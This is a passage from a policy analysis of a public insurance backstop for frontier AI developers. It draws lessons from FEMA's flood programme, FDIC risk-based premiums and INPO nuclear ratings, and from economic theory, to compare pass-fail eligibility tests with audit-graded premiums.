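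The new method also changed the community discount, whose size used to depend on whether a building was inside the mapped flood zone. The discount now applies to the full-risk premium of nearly every policy in the community, inside or outside the zone. An owner's bill therefore reflects both the property's risk and the community's class.

Decades of safety rules did not make the programme solvent. An insurance industry representative told a Senate committee in 2025 that the programme was $22 billion in debt, even after the government had forgiven $16 billion, and that it still charged too little. Congress has asked FEMA to keep premiums affordable and to cover the programme's costs, and building standards cannot reconcile those aims. An AI backstop could face the same problem if Congress worried that accurate premiums would slow American developers.

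### Missed inspections

Until 2019, FEMA aimed to visit every high-risk community at least once every five years. GAO checked FEMA's records from January 2008 to July 2019.

| | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk communities | 156 | 177 |
| Visited as often as FEMA intended | 13% | 5% |
| Never visited in the period | 13% | 31% |
| Visit records left open for three years or more | About 29% | About 23% |

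FEMA blamed a lack of resources, since it often had to send inspectors to help after disasters. It had about 120 specialists, and federal grants paid for another 130 in the states, which together made roughly one for every 90 communities. An open record was supposed to mean that a community still had a problem to fix, but FEMA staff could not tell GAO whether it did or an inspector had just forgotten to close the file. Staff also described probation and suspension as a last resort, and FEMA's guidance set no deadline for using either.

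FEMA accepted all four of GAO's recommendations and had carried them out by September 2024, according to GAO. It introduced a new audit process and a tracking system that moves communities towards probation or suspension if they leave violations unresolved. But FEMA dropped the five-year goal and now chooses communities partly by flood risk and by how interested they are in improving.

An AI insurer would have far fewer places to inspect than the flood programme, but it might be just as reluctant to act on what it found. At the $2 million per check assumed in the previous section, checking ten frontier developers every quarter would cost $80 million a year.

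### The Lee County dispute

In the spring of 2024, while Lee County, Florida, was still recovering from Hurricane Ian, FEMA announced that residents would lose their flood insurance discounts. The dispute was about whether the county and four of its municipalities had enforced the flood rules as people rebuilt. FEMA planned to move all five to class 10, which carries no discount, in October, according to the Cape Coral Breeze's *Officials welcome FEMA's decision to 'pause' action impacting flood insurance discounts* (2024). Estero had a discount of 20 per cent, and the other four had 25 per cent.

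Members of Congress objected within days. They wrote to FEMA that residents already faced the costs of recovery and high inflation (Office of Rep. Donalds, 2024). FEMA paused the decision for 30 days, and in July it let the communities keep their discounts until at least November, according to the local broadcaster WGCU (2024). In August it warned insurers that all five communities might be put on probation (FEMA, *Potential probation from the National Flood Insurance Program*, 2024).

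The part of the county outside its towns and cities kept its 25 per cent discount on 21 November, after months of work to supply the documents FEMA wanted, according to Lee County (2024). The town of Fort Myers Beach learned the same day that it was on probation, WGCU reported. FEMA (2024) cited unresolved compliance problems in its letter to the town, imposed the $50 surcharge and set the move to class 10 for 1 April 2025. The probation ended that month, judging by a letter of 28 April listed on the Town of Fort Myers Beach's *FEMA National Flood Insurance Program* page.

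For a Fort Myers Beach resident whose policy would cost $2,000 at full price, losing the discount adds $500 a year, ten times the surcharge. Withdrawing the discount, a reward for exceeding the minimum, was therefore a stronger penalty than the official one for falling below it, and FEMA could do so without leaving anyone uninsured.

But the penalty fell on every policyholder in town, including those who had rebuilt as the rules required, which helps explain why members of Congress got involved so quickly after the threat. It is hard to tell how much their pressure affected the result. The delays gave the county time to find its records, which is the purpose of a notice period, and FEMA did eventually act against the community it thought had not fixed its problems.

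### When the assessor stopped work

The Insurance Services Office, a private contractor, had run the rating system for FEMA since 1990. It is the same Verisk subsidiary that wrote the standard AI exclusions for insurers. FEMA cancelled its contract in March 2026, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *NFIP Code Blue*. Annual recertifications, verification visits, upgrades and new applications went on hold.

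FEMA said it had no plans to end the rating system and accused the contractor of spreading false information, the Monadnock Ledger-Transcript reported. But Lake County, Florida, which was about to move from a 15 to a 20 per cent discount, was affected. In April, its commissioners asked Congress to restore the funding, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lake County appeals to lawmakers regarding flood insurance premium discounts*.

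In June, FEMA gave the contractor a new agreement worth up to $11.2 million to hand the work over to government staff, according to HigherGov, a database of public contracts. By July, FEMA was approving upgrades again. WGMD's *City of Lewes Earns Improved FEMA Flood Insurance Rating* (2026) reported that month that the Delaware city would move up to class 7 after its five-year check.

An AI backstop with only four or five qualified evaluators could stall in the same way. It would need rules for developers whose checks are due when no evaluator is available. Leaving existing ratings in place for a few months does little harm when they cover building codes, but a frontier developer could release two new models in that time.

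### What an AI backstop could not copy

Flood insurers can find out whether their scoring works because floods are common. The rain that leads to insurance claims recurs more than once every five years on average, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Research Sheds Light on Why the National Flood Insurance Program* (2025). The Wharton Risk Center (2016) found that half of claims are for less than 10 per cent of the building's value.

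Suppose one in 100 insured buildings has a claim each year, and researchers want to know whether a new rule reduces claims by 15 per cent. They compare N building-years of cover under the rule with N outside it. If it does, they expect 0.0085N claims in the first group and 0.01N in the second, a difference of 0.0015N. If claims are independent, chance alone typically shifts the difference by about √(0.0185N). The expected difference is twice that size when N is about 33,000. In practice researchers need a larger N, because one flood can hit a whole town, but with 4.55 million policies the flood programme has plenty of data.

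The AI developer in the running example also has a 1 per cent chance of a loss each year. If five such developers followed a new rule and five did not, researchers would need about 6,600 years to detect the same 15 per cent improvement.

Claims also help insurers choose between models of risk. Dusseau (2026) found that the three catastrophe models behind federal flood premiums came within 4 per cent of historical claims. Among other models, one put flood damage in Florida at about a thirteenth of rival estimates, and another put national damage at about twice rival estimates. An insurer can check these figures against past losses, but it would have almost no such record for choosing between two experts whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differed by a factor of 13.

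The roles also differ. In the flood programme, the community writes and enforces the rules, owners build the houses and hold the policies, and FEMA inspects the community. An AI developer would build the model, run the safeguards and hold the policy. Penalties would be fairer, because a company that broke the rules would lose its own discount, but there would be no local official to check the developer's work. The developer's safety team might do a similar job, but it isn't independent, so an outside auditor would have to do more than FEMA does on its occasional visits.

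FEMA's influence also depends on private insurers leaving most of the market to the government. In May 2026, a council that President Trump set up to review the agency recommended moving some policies to private companies. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could make the building rules harder to enforce, because communities follow them to get federal cover. Private insurers might also take the safest properties and leave the rest to taxpayers. An AI backstop would start in a stronger position because no private insurer sells a developer billions of dollars of cover, but if such a market developed, the safest developers might be the first to leave the backstop.

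A condition is also weaker when nobody knows how long the cover will last. Congress passed 35 short-term extensions of the flood programme between late 2017 and August 2026, by the Congressional Research Service's count. It passed another in September that runs only to 11 December 2026, according to NAHB's *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026). A town can reasonably expect a further extension because millions of voters hold policies, but ten AI developers could not count on one. A developer asked to spend $50 million a year on a safety measure would want to know whether the cover it earned would still exist the following spring.

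## Pass-fail tests, graded premiums, or both

The flood programme sells cover only in communities that meet a minimum standard, and gives discounts to those that exceed it. An AI backstop could do both or only one. With a test alone, every developer that passes gets cover on the same terms. With a graded premium alone, any developer can buy cover, and riskier ones pay more. With both, a developer has to pass the test to buy cover, and its premium depends on its audit grade.

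### What a better grade has to be worth

Suppose a developer without special safeguards has a 0.4 per cent chance each year of causing an accident with damages of at least $21 billion, enough to use up the whole $20 billion public layer. Meeting the required standard cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent, and a further step costing $10 million a year cuts it to 0.1 per cent. Counting only these accidents, the government's expected annual bill is the probability multiplied by $20 billion, so it falls from $80 million to $40 million, and then to $20 million.

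The further step costs $10 million and saves taxpayers $20 million, so it is worth taking. But if every developer that passes pays a flat $40 million, the developer gets no discount for taking it. A premium that fully reflected risk would fall by $20 million, leaving the developer $10 million better off. The step would also make the developer and its insurers less likely to lose the first $1 billion, but that is worth only $1 million a year, and the figures here leave it out.

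If an audit-graded premium passes on only a share, r, of the $20 million saving, the step pays for itself when:

20r > 10

So r has to exceed one half.

| Terms for a developer that has passed | Premium without the step | Premium with the step | Gain or loss after paying for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat premium | $40 million | $40 million | Loses $10 million |
| Graded premium, r = 0.3 | $40 million | $34 million | Loses $4 million |
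| Graded premium, r = 0.8 | $40 million | $24 million | Gains $6 million |
| Fully risk-based premium | $40 million | $20 million | Gains $10 million |

Grading mistakes lower r. Suppose two grades differ in price by $20 million, and auditors give each developer the grade it deserves with probability a. A developer that takes the step gets the discount with probability a, and one that skips it gets the discount by mistake with probability 1 − a. The step therefore raises the expected discount by 20(2a − 1) million dollars, so r is 2a − 1. The step would be worthwhile only if auditors were right more than 75 per cent of the time.

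Poor grading does even more damage if the government has no test. Suppose the safeguards needed to reach the required standard cost $15 million a year and save taxpayers $40 million. If the premium reflects only 30% of that saving (r = 0.3), it falls by $12 million, and the developer doesn't install them. A test would still require them, which is the simplest argument for using both a test and graded premiums.

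### If the probabilities are wrong by a factor of ten

Nobody can measure these probabilities with much confidence. Suppose the government sets a fully risk-based premium from the figures above, and the true probabilities are ten times lower or higher.

| True yearly probability at the required standard | What the further step really saves taxpayers | Effect of the $20 million discount |
|---|---|---|
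| 0.02% | $2 million a year | The developer spends $10 million to save taxpayers $2 million |
| 0.2% | $20 million a year | The developer takes a step that is worth taking |
| 2% | $200 million a year | The developer takes the step, then pays $20 million for cover that costs taxpayers $200 million |

If the true figures are ten times higher, the developer makes the right decision about this step but may get the next one wrong. Another safeguard costing $50 million might halve the risk again and save taxpayers $100 million, but the developer would skip it because the premium would fall by only $10 million.

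The government relies on the same estimates when it decides what a test should require. The $15 million of required safeguards would save only $4 million if the true probabilities were ten times lower, and $400 million if they were ten times higher. In the second case, the test already requires the safeguards even though the government badly underestimated their value. So an underestimate matters less for safeguards already in the test than for those that depend on a discount.

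### Shavell on rules and liability

The standard economic argument for combining a rule with a financial incentive comes from *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984). The paper compares safety rules with liability, under which people pay for harm after they cause it.

In the model, each party spends x on care, which lowers its probability of an accident, p(x). An accident causes harm h, which varies between parties. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)h for each party. Each party knows its own h, but a regulator knows only the distribution of h across the population, so it has to set the same standard for everyone. As a result, low-risk parties spend too much on care and high-risk parties spend too little.

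Liability lets each party use what it knows about its own risk, but a party may escape a lawsuit or lack the money to pay full damages. Suppose a party spends x on care, and p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident that causes harm h. If the chance of a lawsuit after an accident is q and the party's assets are y, the party minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). It therefore takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or y is below h.

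Shavell finds that using both is usually best. Liability leads the riskier parties to do more than the rule requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would with the rule alone. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. With a rule alone, the best standard is $86.12 of care. If parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of facing a lawsuit, the best standard falls to $70, and most parties exceed it. If they have $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance, the best standard is again $86.12, and none exceed it.

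Frontier developers may be in the last position, where a party that causes $100,000 of harm expects to pay at most $30,000, or 30 per cent. A developer with $4 billion that causes $21 billion of damage can pay at most 19 per cent of the damage, even if it is certain to lose in court. Liability would add little to a rule for such a company, so the government would have no reason to relax the rule.

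A premium can work despite a company's lack of assets, because a developer that could never pay $21 billion can still pay $40 million a year. But Shavell points out that a court can look at the harm that happened, while whoever sets an advance charge has to estimate harm that may never happen. A premium therefore loses some of liability's advantage over a rule. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011), Shavell recommends using liability as fully as possible and adding a tax for what it misses. For a backstop, that would mean keeping the private retention as large as developers can bear and charging a premium for the public layer.

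The assumption that each party knows its own risk is also doubtful for AI. A developer knows its systems better than the government does, but it may not know any better how often they will cause a catastrophe. Shavell considers a version of the model in which the regulator knows something about the danger that the parties do not. Rules then do better if the parties underestimate the risk. A public insurer might be in this position if it had read every developer's audits and learned of an attack that had succeeded against three developers but was unknown to a fourth.

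*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) also compares administrative costs. Courts act only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors have to work every year, so regulation can cost more to administer. This is a weak objection to inspections that cost a few million dollars when $20 billion is at stake.

### Weitzman on prices and quantities

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asks whether a government should set a price and let producers decide how much to produce, or order a fixed amount. If the government knew every cost and benefit, it could get the same result either way. The choice matters when the government is unsure what compliance will cost.

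Suppose the further step would cost one developer $10 million and another $30 million, and the government cannot tell which is which. Each developer that takes the step saves taxpayers $20 million. Ordering both to take it would cost $40 million and save $40 million, for no net gain, the same as ordering neither. If the government instead offers a $20 million discount for taking the step, only the developer with the lower cost will take it, for a net gain of $10 million.

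Weitzman derives a formula for the average advantage of a price over an order:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² measures uncertainty about the extra cost of each further unit of safety. C″ is how quickly that extra cost rises, and B″ is how quickly the extra benefit changes, which is normally negative because the extra benefit falls. A price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when costs curve more sharply than benefits.

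In the premium example, each cut of 0.1 percentage points saves taxpayers $20 million, so the benefit rises in a straight line, B″ is zero and a price is better. But some safeguards have a threshold. If thieves need only one way into the server that holds a model's weights, closing four of five entry points may achieve almost nothing. A developer offered a discount for each one might close the four cheapest, leaving the fifth open. Weitzman gives a similar example from war, a defence just strong enough to stop the enemy's attack, and argues that orders work better in such cases. This is a good reason to make basic security a pass-fail test and to use discounts where extra effort brings steady gains.

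Weitzman also finds that prices do better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because those with low costs can then produce more. This advantage would be smaller with ten frontier developers that use similar methods.

In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) object that Weitzman considers only a single fixed price. A government could instead publish a schedule of charges that rises with the harm, and each company would then weigh its own costs against the harm it causes. They prove that a schedule equal to the expected harm beats a fixed limit even when the government is unsure how large the harm will be. They also cite a 1976 result by Roberts and Spence that combining a limit with a fixed tax beats either alone.

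Kaplow and Shavell's rule would change the premium considerably. Suppose the government thinks the true probabilities are equally likely to be a tenth of the original estimates, equal to them or ten times as high. At the required standard, the expected public cost is the average of $4 million, $40 million and $400 million, or $148 million. The further step would halve this, saving $74 million. A premium based on the middle estimate would be far too low. If the government charged the average, the developer would take the $10 million step even if r were only 14 per cent. However, a developer that believed the lowest estimate would probably refuse to pay $148 million for cover it thought was worth $4 million, so this premium might work only if cover were compulsory.

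A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the government can observe how much of a harmful activity a company carries out, such as how much sulphur dioxide it emits. Weitzman notes that prices may be at a severe disadvantage when a cheap test can show whether a producer has reached some level, but nobody can easily measure output on a continuous scale. In his example, pollution seeping from open-pit mines is hard to measure, but an inspector can easily check what equipment a mine uses. AI auditors are in a similar position when they can see that a filter covers every route to a model but cannot say how much it reduces the risk.

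An eligibility test is also weaker than the fixed limits in these papers. Kaplow and Shavell describe such a limit as a charge of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive charge above it. If a backstop is voluntary, a developer that fails the test loses only the value of the cover. For the $4 billion company in the running example, that value was $30 million a year, so the test works like a fairly low charge for failing.

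### Why a certificate may reveal only a pass

A graded premium requires detailed grades, but a certifier may prefer to sell only a pass-fail result. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. The certifier can still keep much of the value that certification creates.

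Suppose five developers have expected public costs of $20 million, $40 million, $60 million, $80 million and $100 million. An insurer charges each certified developer the expected cost its certificate implies, and charges anyone without a certificate $100 million. If the only certifier reports exact costs, a certificate is worth $80 million to the safest developer and nothing to the riskiest. The certifier has to charge everyone the same fee, so it can earn at most $120 million, by selling two certificates at $60 million or three at $40 million. If it instead gives all five the same pass, the insurer can't tell which developers are safer and charges each of them the average, $60 million. Each certificate then saves its holder $40 million, so the certifier can earn nearly $200 million.

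This depends on the certifier choosing what to disclose and keeping the fees. A public insurer could refuse to recognise any certifier that withheld its detailed scores, and could set the fee itself. Lizzeri also finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. That would help if a government licensed several verification organisations, but they might also compete to be lenient.

In this example the five developers' risks are fixed, but a real developer can become safer. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models a seller that chooses its quality. In the model, certification raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers could observe it themselves.

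Whether developers have to take part also affects how much detail a scheme can reveal. *Coarse Grades* compares two American energy labels. Energy Star, which is voluntary, shows only that a product meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the energy use itself. A developer that expected a mediocre grade might stay out of a voluntary AI scheme but could not avoid a compulsory one. Underwriters Laboratories, a private product certifier, usually keeps exact test results confidential. An AI certifier could also withhold exact results from the public but give them to the insurer.

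### US deposit insurance

The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has combined tests with graded premiums since 1993. It reviews a bank's application before insuring its deposits. Examiners then rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. Premiums depend partly on these ratings and partly on capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer lose money. As a bank's capital falls, its supervisors must take stricter action.

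For nearly 60 years, however, the FDIC charged every bank the same rate. After many banks failed in the 1980s, Congress ordered the FDIC in 1991 to charge riskier banks more. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) compares the first graded rates with how often banks in each category failed within five years. It calculates the failure rates from 1985 to 2000 data, and assigns banks from before 1993 to the category they would have been in.

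| Capital | Examiners' rating 1 or 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 23 cents; 0.77% failed | 26 cents; 2.67% failed | 29 cents; 6.78% failed |
| Adequately capitalised | 26 cents; 2.03% failed | 29 cents; 5.51% failed | 30 cents; 14.43% failed |
| Less than adequately capitalised | 29 cents; 2.30% failed | 30 cents; 7.10% failed | 31 cents; 28.84% failed |

The premiums are per $100 of domestic deposits. The categories sorted banks by risk very well. Banks in the worst category failed 37 times as often as banks in the best, but paid only 35 per cent more. A bank with $1 billion of deposits paid $2.3 million a year in the best category and $3.1 million in the worst. If premiums had risen in proportion to failures, it would have paid about $86 million in the worst category. By this rough measure, r was about 1 per cent. The FDIC acknowledged that the best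 banks were overpaying to some extent, which would make r somewhat higher, but still far below one half.

The FDIC kept the range narrow for two reasons. It had to rebuild its fund, and most of the money had to come from healthy banks because most banks were healthy. It also worried that an accurate premium would push a weak bank into failure, leaving the FDIC to pay the depositors. An AI insurer could probably let premiums vary more, because a large frontier developer could pay $80 million a year much more easily than a weak bank could pay an accurate premium. The insurer would still have the same worry about small developers.

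The premiums became even less useful when the fund reached its target. From 1996, the law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks, and for about ten years more than 95 per cent of banks paid nothing. Riskier banks in that group got the same free cover as safer ones. Congress ended the ban in 2006, and the next year's rates varied much more widely, from 5 to 43 cents. The FDIC still charged weaker banks considerably less than past failures among such banks would have justified.

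Garnett and colleagues show that the categories predicted failure. This doesn't establish that the premiums made banks more careful, and their narrow range makes a large effect unlikely in the early years. Hundreds of banks failed in the two crises that shaped the system, the second after graded premiums had begun. Examiners and capital rules may have prevented many other failures, but the premiums probably contributed little.

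For the 2007 rates, the FDIC wanted a statistical model to distinguish between small banks in the best category. Few banks had failed in the preceding years, so the model predicted the chance of a more common event, a downgrade by examiners within a year. After hundreds more banks had failed, FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) based premiums for established small banks on a model of failure over three years.

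An AI insurer could copy the FDIC's earlier method by predicting which developers will fail a recheck. Several checks a year at ten developers would produce some data fairly quickly. But the FDIC knew from earlier crises that poorly rated banks failed more often, while an AI insurer would have no record of catastrophes to show whether developers that fail rechecks are more likely to cause one.

### Peer ratings of nuclear plants

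American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, some on loan from other operators, spent two weeks at each site and several more weeks on preparation and review.

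INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. INPO reveals the grades to operators' chief executives at a private meeting, where any executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why to the others.

The grades also affect insurance. Operators insure damage to their own plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that, according to Captive International, provides essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities. NEIL charges top-rated sites less. Its staff can look at the grades at INPO's office but cannot take copies. NEIL also has an eligibility test, which requires an operator to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight. No operator had ever left INPO,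 and the commission thought that NEIL's board would quickly consider withdrawing cover from any that did.

These premiums are for insurance on operators' own property. A separate policy covers liability to the public, and the average single-reactor site paid about $1.1 million for it in 2025, according to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. An AI backstop would cover harm to other people, which a developer has less reason to prevent than a nuclear operator has to prevent the destruction of its own plant.

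US nuclear plants became much more reliable after INPO began its reviews. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's head gave the commission in 2010. Reactors' output had risen from about 63 per cent of maximum in the 1980s to 91 per cent. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its former level.

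It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO, and harder to isolate the effect of the premiums. Federal regulators were also inspecting the plants, and operators could make more money by running them more reliably. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives the operators' staff most of the credit. The best-known example of INPO's influence had little to do with insurance. From 1984, its inspectors repeatedly reported problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees sleeping at work. The federal regulator ordered a shutdown, INPO harshly criticised the owner's restart plan, and several executives lost their jobs.

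Nuclear operators had unusually strong reasons to care about one another's safety. Devanney, a critic of the federal regulator, points out that the Price-Anderson Act makes them insure each other against a large accident. An industry pool beneath an AI backstop could have a similar effect. If ten developers had to split equally the first $10 billion of a catastrophe above the private retention, each would owe $1 billion for a rival's accident and so would have good reason to ask how the rival was testing its models.

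AI developers might find peer inspections much harder to accept than nuclear operators do. In INPO's reviews, engineers from one company examine another company's plant. The commission warned that oil companies might resist this to protect their technology, and might worry about antitrust claims. AI developers could have the same concern about their technology, since OpenAI's engineers could learn a great deal from two weeks inside Anthropic. An AI scheme could copy INPO's private grades and their link to premiums, but would probably need independent inspectors.

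INPO also has weaknesses that an AI scheme could inherit. Its board consists of industry executives, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether industry funding compromises its impartiality. The public cannot see the grades. GAO investigated a concern that the NRC might treat INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own oversight. A public AI insurer might similarly rely on private auditors' high ratings instead of checking developers itself.

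The NRC's own ratings are much less useful for setting a premium. Davies (2026) reports in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* that the NRC placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top of its five categories for 2025 and the other five in the second. About 95 per cent of those rated were therefore in the top group, as with the FDIC's early categories. An AI insurer with five grades could also have what is in effect a pass-fail test if nearly everyone it rated received the top grade.

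### Small developers

Tests can favour large companies because much of the cost of meeting them is fixed. Suppose a developer must spend $15 million a year on required safeguards, $8 million on quarterly checks and $1 million on an audit. That total is 0.12 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 6 per cent for one with $400 million. The smaller company might decide not to build frontier models, or sell itself to a larger one. Large companies could also ask for requirements that they already meet and newcomers do not.

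Lowering the standard for small companies would be a poor solution, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a small company owns it. The government could instead pay for the audit and checks from a levy based on revenue. In this example, that would cut the smaller company's cost to $15 million, or under 4 per cent of revenue. INPO similarly charges operators according to how many reactors they own.

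A graded premium would not necessarily help small developers. Even a flat $40 million premium would be a tenth of the smaller company's revenue, and auditors might give a new company a worse grade if they knew less about it. But mispriced cover can favour newcomers. When the FDIC charged most banks nothing, more than 1,100 new banks insured $262 billion in deposits without having paid a premium, while older banks had already paid to build up the fund. The FDIC's chairman complained in 2005 that older, slower-growing banks were subsidising new and fast-growing ones. Free AI cover could similarly reward a company for growing faster than its safety team.

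### False precision

An insurer that charges one developer $20 million and another $40 million implies that it can tell a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent. It would take about 3,000 accident-free years to show from experience alone that the risk was below 0.1 per cent. A detailed grade could also make an estimate look more scientific than it is, and executives or legislators might rely on it when deciding whether to release a model.

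This is a strong objection to treating the premium as a measurement of risk, but a weaker one to using discounts as incentives. The government could offer $12 million off the premium to developers that take the $10 million step and let an auditor verify it. To do so, the government would need to be fairly confident that the step saves more than $10 million, which is much easier than knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe. If the step saved only $2 million, as in the low case above, the discount would still be a mistake.

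Fewer grades would also help. In 2007 the FDIC reduced its nine risk categories to four, mainly by combining those with similar failure rates. An AI insurer has no such data, so it would struggle to justify more than two or three grades. But when grades are broad, a developer gains nothing from improvements that leave it in the same grade. Communities face the same problem with flood discounts.

### Paying to stay dangerous

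A graded premium without a pass-fail test lets a developer buy cover without fixing its safeguards. If the safeguards needed to meet the required standard would cost a developer $60 million a year but cut its premium only from $80 million to $40 million, the developer would save money by paying the higher premium and keeping the 0.4 per cent risk.

Defenders of prices can reply that the developer should not spend $60 million on safeguards that save taxpayers only $40 million, which would be convincing if taxpayers bore all the harm. But suppose the accident causes $100 billion of damage, $79 billion of it above the cap. Halving the risk from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent would then prevent an expected $200 million of damage a year, while the premium would still fall by only $40 million. The developer would therefore not buy the safeguards, even though society would gain from them.

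The government could also charge for damage above the cap. At a risk of 0.4 per cent, this would raise the premium from $80 million to $396 million. But the developer would be paying for $99 billion of damage and receiving $20 billion of cover, so it would probably leave a voluntary scheme.

A pass-fail test would not necessarily make this developer safer, because the developer might fail, operate without cover, pay no premium and keep the same 0.4 per cent risk. A graded premium would at least have raised $80 million a year towards compensating victims. So the objection to letting developers pay to stay dangerous is strongest when failing the test would also stop them from operating.

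The government could also use both for a limited time, much as bank supervisors impose stricter measures while a weak bank remains insured. A developer that fell below the standard could pay the $80 million rate during the 30-day notice period suggested earlier. The extra $40 million a year is only about $3 million over 30 days, so the refusal to cover new releases would probably push the developer to act more than the higher premium would.
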